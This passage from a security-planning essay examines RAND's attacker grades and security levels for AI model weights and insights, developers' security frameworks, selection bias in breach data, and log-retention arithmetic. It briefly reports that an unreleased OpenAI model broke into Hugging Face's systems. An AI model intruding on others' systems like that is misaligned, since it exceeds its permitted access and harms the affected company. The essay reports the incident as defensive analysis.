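| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
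| OC4 | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise |

Next they listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach and steal the weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. A vector could qualify on any of three grounds:

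- The researchers found evidence that attackers had used it successfully in the real world.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it was nascent but likely, as with several attacks specific to AI systems.
- Several experts testified that attackers had used it, although no public evidence existed. This applied to a small number of advanced methods used by some states.

The experts then helped score how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with basic security, allowing for whether the attackers would be willing to try. The scores are rough averages, because some experts gave comments instead of numbers and most assessed only a minority of the vectors.

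RAND disregarded an expert's score if existing evidence directly contradicted it, for instance if the expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. Public evidence can seldom show that a group is incapable of an attack nobody has seen, so the rule probably raised more scores than it lowered. This is a sensible precaution when many attacks stay secret, but it makes exaggerated scores harder to correct.

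Finally, the researchers defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop attackers of the same grade. They put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it prevents. For example, if the experts scored an attack 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 for the five grades, the defence against it would belong in SL3.

Under this rule, many errors in the scores don't affect the security levels. The level would stay the same if the experts gave OC4 a 4 when the truth was 3. But if they gave OC3 a 1 when the truth was 2, the defence would move from SL3 to SL4, and a company that had built only to SL3 would lack it. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weakest grades and higher for OC4 or OC5, so the levels assigned to their defences depend on the experts distinguishing "infeasible" from "just feasible" for attacks with little public evidence.

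Besides applying the rule, the researchers revised the levels in repeated consultations with the experts, partly to provide backup when a defence fails. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

### RAND's doubts about its own evidence

RAND warns that an analysis based only on detected operations would "systematically underestimate the feasibility and frequency of advanced attack vectors". Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. They were describing attacks that officials already know about, possibly including some by their own governments, so undetected attacks would add to the total.

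RAND follows its own warning when it discusses zero-days. Google's researchers have counted an average of 30 a year in real attacks since 2014, and RAND treats that figure as a lower bound. RAND is less careful when it says that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before they are discovered. It cites a 2017 RAND study of zero-day flaws, which measured how long flaws stay secret, not how long intruders go unnoticed. Half of the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025 came to light within 122 days. Undetected intruders may well stay for years, but nobody has measured how many do.

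The experts agreed more about attackers graded OC1 to OC3 than about those graded OC4 and OC5. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers see tens of thousands of attacks a year from the two weakest grades, but that there is "huge uncertainty" about the strongest. Some experts thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others thought no physically possible defense would.

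Nevo rejects both the view that standard security practice is adequate and the view that states can steal any secret they want, but his evidence against the first is better. Known breaches of well-defended organisations are enough to prove that standard practice can fail. Against the second view, he says that countries have sometimes wanted a secret and not obtained it. This is harder to establish, because a successful theft might never have come to light.

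The experts' views of the defences followed the same pattern. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 would stop every attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones matter most. Selection bias could explain some of this, because experts learn about common attacks from the same cases but about rare and secret ones from different cases. The disagreement may also arise because strong attackers are harder to assess.

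RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still called protecting weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites RAND's report and U.S. government rules for classified facilities and for limiting electromagnetic leaks from equipment. These rules may reflect what agencies know about secret attacks, but outsiders cannot check how much of each rule is based on real cases.

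### From model weights to research ideas

In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The details an intruder took from OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 may have included some of these insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are harder to contain than model weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

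The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, so a company can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold them. For example, copying 2,000 gigabytes at a limit of 5 gigabytes a day would take 400 days. An insight may fit in a few sentences, so such a limit would not stop an employee from repeating it at a conference.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five grades of attacker and list 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing information out of employees in conversation. The team also dropped, split and added other vectors, so the list is not simply the original 38 plus these six. For example, it omits password guessing, but companies would still need to defend against that because the new security levels build on the old ones.

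They also changed the criteria for including an attack vector. Each vector had to help an attacker obtain insights directly, need its own security measures, differ from the attacks on weights or need adapting from them, and be distinct enough for professionals to recognise. It also had to be feasible, and real-world evidence was one way to show that. These criteria define evidence less precisely than the 2024 study did, so readers can less easily tell which of the newer vectors rest on real cases and which on expert opinion.

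The 2026 scores may also differ in meaning from those of 2024. The 2026 study drew on 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. According to the methods chapter, they rated each attack as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score would then mean that many experts considered the attack feasible, not that it would probably succeed. If all 20 thought an attack would work one time in ten and called that feasible, it would get the top score. Another chapter, however, says that the experts rated attacks from 1 to 5, as in 2024.

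The experts thought even amateurs could carry out several attacks, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. They worried most about human intelligence, such as spies who bribe or befriend employees. They disagreed about advanced physical protection, such as shielded rooms. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought it essential against states, while some with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds questioned whether it was necessary or worth the cost.

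The two groups have probably seen different cases. An investigator who studies logs and malware will not find a hidden microphone, whereas an intelligence officer may have planted one. Each group may also favour the defences it knows best. The study alone cannot show which explanation matters more.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as conditional. It estimates the protection a company would need against a given attacker, but leaves the company to decide which insights deserve that protection. They also do not try to quantify the damage from a theft. They cite Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (April 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, as an example of quantitative forecasting. The record of known weight thefts is nearly empty, so a forecaster could not use it to find how often weights are stolen.

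### What AI developers promise to stop

Anthropic describes its security in terms of attackers. In May 2025, it introduced a set of protections called ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is separate from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard's list of covered attackers, which included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". The standard therefore did not cover state programmes that devise new attacks for a particular target. In the same month, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state had compromised. The resulting standard comes close to protecting against RAND's OC3, except for the most capable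 insiders.

ASL-3 probably would not have covered the intruders behind BRICKSTORM, because they used a zero-day in at least one case and seem to have prepared separate malware for each victim. A company that fully met the standard could still have its model weights stolen by such a group.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and updated it to version 3.3 that May. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company recalls expecting that some later safeguards, such as strong protection against states misusing its models, would be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone.

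Anthropic's earlier policy named MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue as an example of good practice for identifying threats. The catalogue relies mainly on published reports, so a company that used nothing else would miss whatever those reports leave out. But many of the controls that Anthropic announced in October 2024 would work however the intruder got in. For example, more than one person would have to approve access to the model weights. The company also planned decoys, including fake weights, which could reveal an intruder whose methods no vendor had described.

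OpenAI's public description uses attacker grades less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to independent audits and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and lists protections such as encryption and approval by several people. The framework's security overview mentions network, device and personnel risks but no class of attacker, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI expects to stop OC3 or OC4. An audit can confirm that a company operates the controls it describes, but not that they would stop a particular intelligence service.

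OpenAI bases its precautions on what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2*, it does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. The outside analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that High capability triggers security controls but that the framework did not yet specify the response to Critical capability.

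In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident, along with early evidence that another model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The incident could influence the new rules because people had discovered it, whereas a state's undetected theft of a model's weights could not have prompted any revision.

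*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Anthropic for not setting a quantitative security threshold. A number would make the promise clearer, but the company's own history could hardly confirm that the threshold was met. If a developer detects half of all weight thefts and its risk of theft is 30 percent a year, it still has a 61 percent chance of detecting none in three years (0.85³). At a risk of 5 percent a year, the chance is 93 percent. Three years without a detected theft are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower risk.

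### Which planning claims survive selection bias

A single well-documented intrusion can prove that an attack is possible, no matter how many others are missing from the public record. To show that an attack is common, or that a defence is sufficient, a planner also needs to know about the missing cases.

| Planning claim | What would establish it | What missing cases do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Spies can steal source code without alerting endpoint software | One well-documented theft | Nothing |
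| Spies usually enter through edge appliances | A representative sample of intrusions | They can change which method looks most common |
| Half of spies are caught within 122 days | The outcome of every intrusion, including undetected ones | They make detection look faster and more reliable |
| Physical keys block logins with stolen passwords | A recorded attempt that the keys stopped | Little |
| Physical keys are enough to keep spies out | Knowledge of the other ways in | They hide the keys' failures |

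A claim that an attack is possible can still be wrong. Investigators may have misidentified how the intruder got in, or the victim may have lacked a defence that an AI developer has. The planner also needs to know who carried out the attack, because an attack that is possible for OC5 may not be possible for OC3. The planner can check these points by examining one case closely, without estimating how many other cases exist.

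RAND's levels depend mostly on claims about which attacks are possible, since a defence qualifies once an attack scores above 1. However, one of its recommendations for SL2 is to prioritise the most common attacks, such as those on email and passwords. This advice is fairly safe at SL2, which is meant to stop OC2 attackers, because investigators see many of their attacks. It would be risky at SL4, because the most common attacks in the record may not be the ones that states use most.

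Planners can sometimes compare defences by calculation, without estimating how often attacks happen. In an example Nevo gives to Rodriguez and Harris, 50 employees can copy the weights, and each has an independent 98 percent chance of never stealing them. The chance that none of the 50 steals them is about 36 percent (0.98⁵⁰). If ten employees had access, it would be about 82 percent. The 98 percent is an assumption, but the advice to give fewer people access does not depend on its exact value.

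A company still cannot tell from a list of possible attacks where to spend its money first. RAND recommends putting one level's controls properly in place before investing in the next, and warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a developer with perfect software and an unguarded server room could still lose its weights.

### How long to keep logs

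A planner can use biased figures without trusting them completely, for example when deciding how long to keep logs. Anthropic's planned ASL-3 controls include log retention, but the company does not say for how long. In RAND's summary of its security levels, SL1 requires an access log and SL4 requires hardware protection for monitoring logs, but the summary does not give a retention period either.

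Suppose that an intruder's stay follows an exponential pattern, meaning that the chance of detection is the same every day, and that the investigation starts on the day of detection. The logs miss the intruder's entry whenever the stay is longer than the retention period. Then

share of entries missed = e^(−log retention ÷ average stay) = 2^(−log retention ÷ median stay)

The table applies this to the median for Mandiant's espionage cases and the average for BRICKSTORM.

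| Logs kept for | Entries missed if the median stay is 122 days | Entries missed if the average stay is 393 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60% | 80% |
| 1 year | 13% | 39.5% |
| 2 years | 2% | 16% |

To miss only 10 percent of entries, a company would need to keep its logs for about 405 days in the first case and 905 days in the second.

The result for the median depends less on the exponential assumption. If the median stay is 122 days, at least half of the intruders stayed that long, so 90-day logs miss at least half of the entries however the stays are distributed. The average doesn't guarantee this, because a few long stays can raise it. If nine intruders stayed 60 days and one stayed 3,390, the average would also be 393 days, but 90-day logs would miss only one entry in ten.

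Most of the likely errors in these figures would make the share of missed entries too low. Investigators may have underestimated the length of some stays because the earliest evidence had expired. If the true BRICKSTORM average were 600 days, logs kept for a year would miss 54 percent of entries instead of 39.5. Investigations can also begin long after an intruder has left, for example when a vendor publishes a new detection rule. If the intruder left 180 days before the search, logs kept for a year cover only the last 185 days of the stay. With an average stay of 393 days, they would miss 62 percent of entries.

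A planner can therefore be fairly confident that keeping logs for 90 days is too short, even though the published figures are biased. Planners can be much less confident that one year is enough, because each of these errors makes that less likely. The right period also depends on the cost of storage. A developer that keeps its weights on a few central servers, as RAND recommends, could keep detailed logs of those servers for several years without paying to store equally detailed logs for every laptop.

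Keeping logs longer doesn't help when an intruder works from an appliance that records almost nothing. The company then needs to send that device's network traffic records elsewhere or replace the device.

### The case against relying on unpublished evidence

RAND accepts unpublished testimony, which reduces the bias from relying on public cases, but readers cannot question the witnesses or examine the attacks they describe. The witnesses also may not be independent. If three former officials heard about an attack in the same classified briefing, they could all repeat the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation from three sources.

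Experts from security companies and intelligence agencies may also benefit from a frightening account of the threat, while staff at AI companies may have an incentive to play it down, because strict security slows their work. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

Later disclosures have confirmed that states can keep methods secret for years. RAND's examples include differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking technique that became public in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the NSA already knew of it then. But such examples are a biased sample, because secret techniques that exist can later be revealed, while nobody is likely to announce that a feared technique never existed. The confirmed cases therefore cannot show how often unpublished warnings are right.

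Bad testimony can lead a developer to spend heavily on the wrong defence. Suppose that common failures, such as exposed passwords, give a developer a 20 percent chance of losing its weights each year, and that spending $10 million on basic security would halve that risk. The same money could instead pay for shielded rooms that completely stop one rare attack. The rooms are the better purchase only if that attack has more than a 10 percent chance of succeeding each year. An expert who puts the chance at 15 percent would therefore buy the rooms, while a sceptic who puts it at 1 percent would buy basic security, and the absence of public cases could not show which of them was right.

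If the expert's testimony is right, a company that waits for a public case before acting leaves the larger risk in place, and some protections take years to build. RAND advises companies that expect to need a high security level soon to start early on the measures with long lead times, while they put the basic ones in place.

Planners can also show where they rely on testimony. RAND's appendix gives real-world examples of the attack vectors, and similar cases where it lacks direct evidence. A developer could go further and record whether each planned defence is based on a public case, expert judgement or unpublished testimony. It could then start with the defences that are useful even if the testimony is wrong. For example, giving fewer people access to the weights reduces the risk from both bribed employees and ordinary stolen passwords. A shielded room protects against far fewer kinds of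 attack, so the case for building one depends much more on whether the testimony is right.
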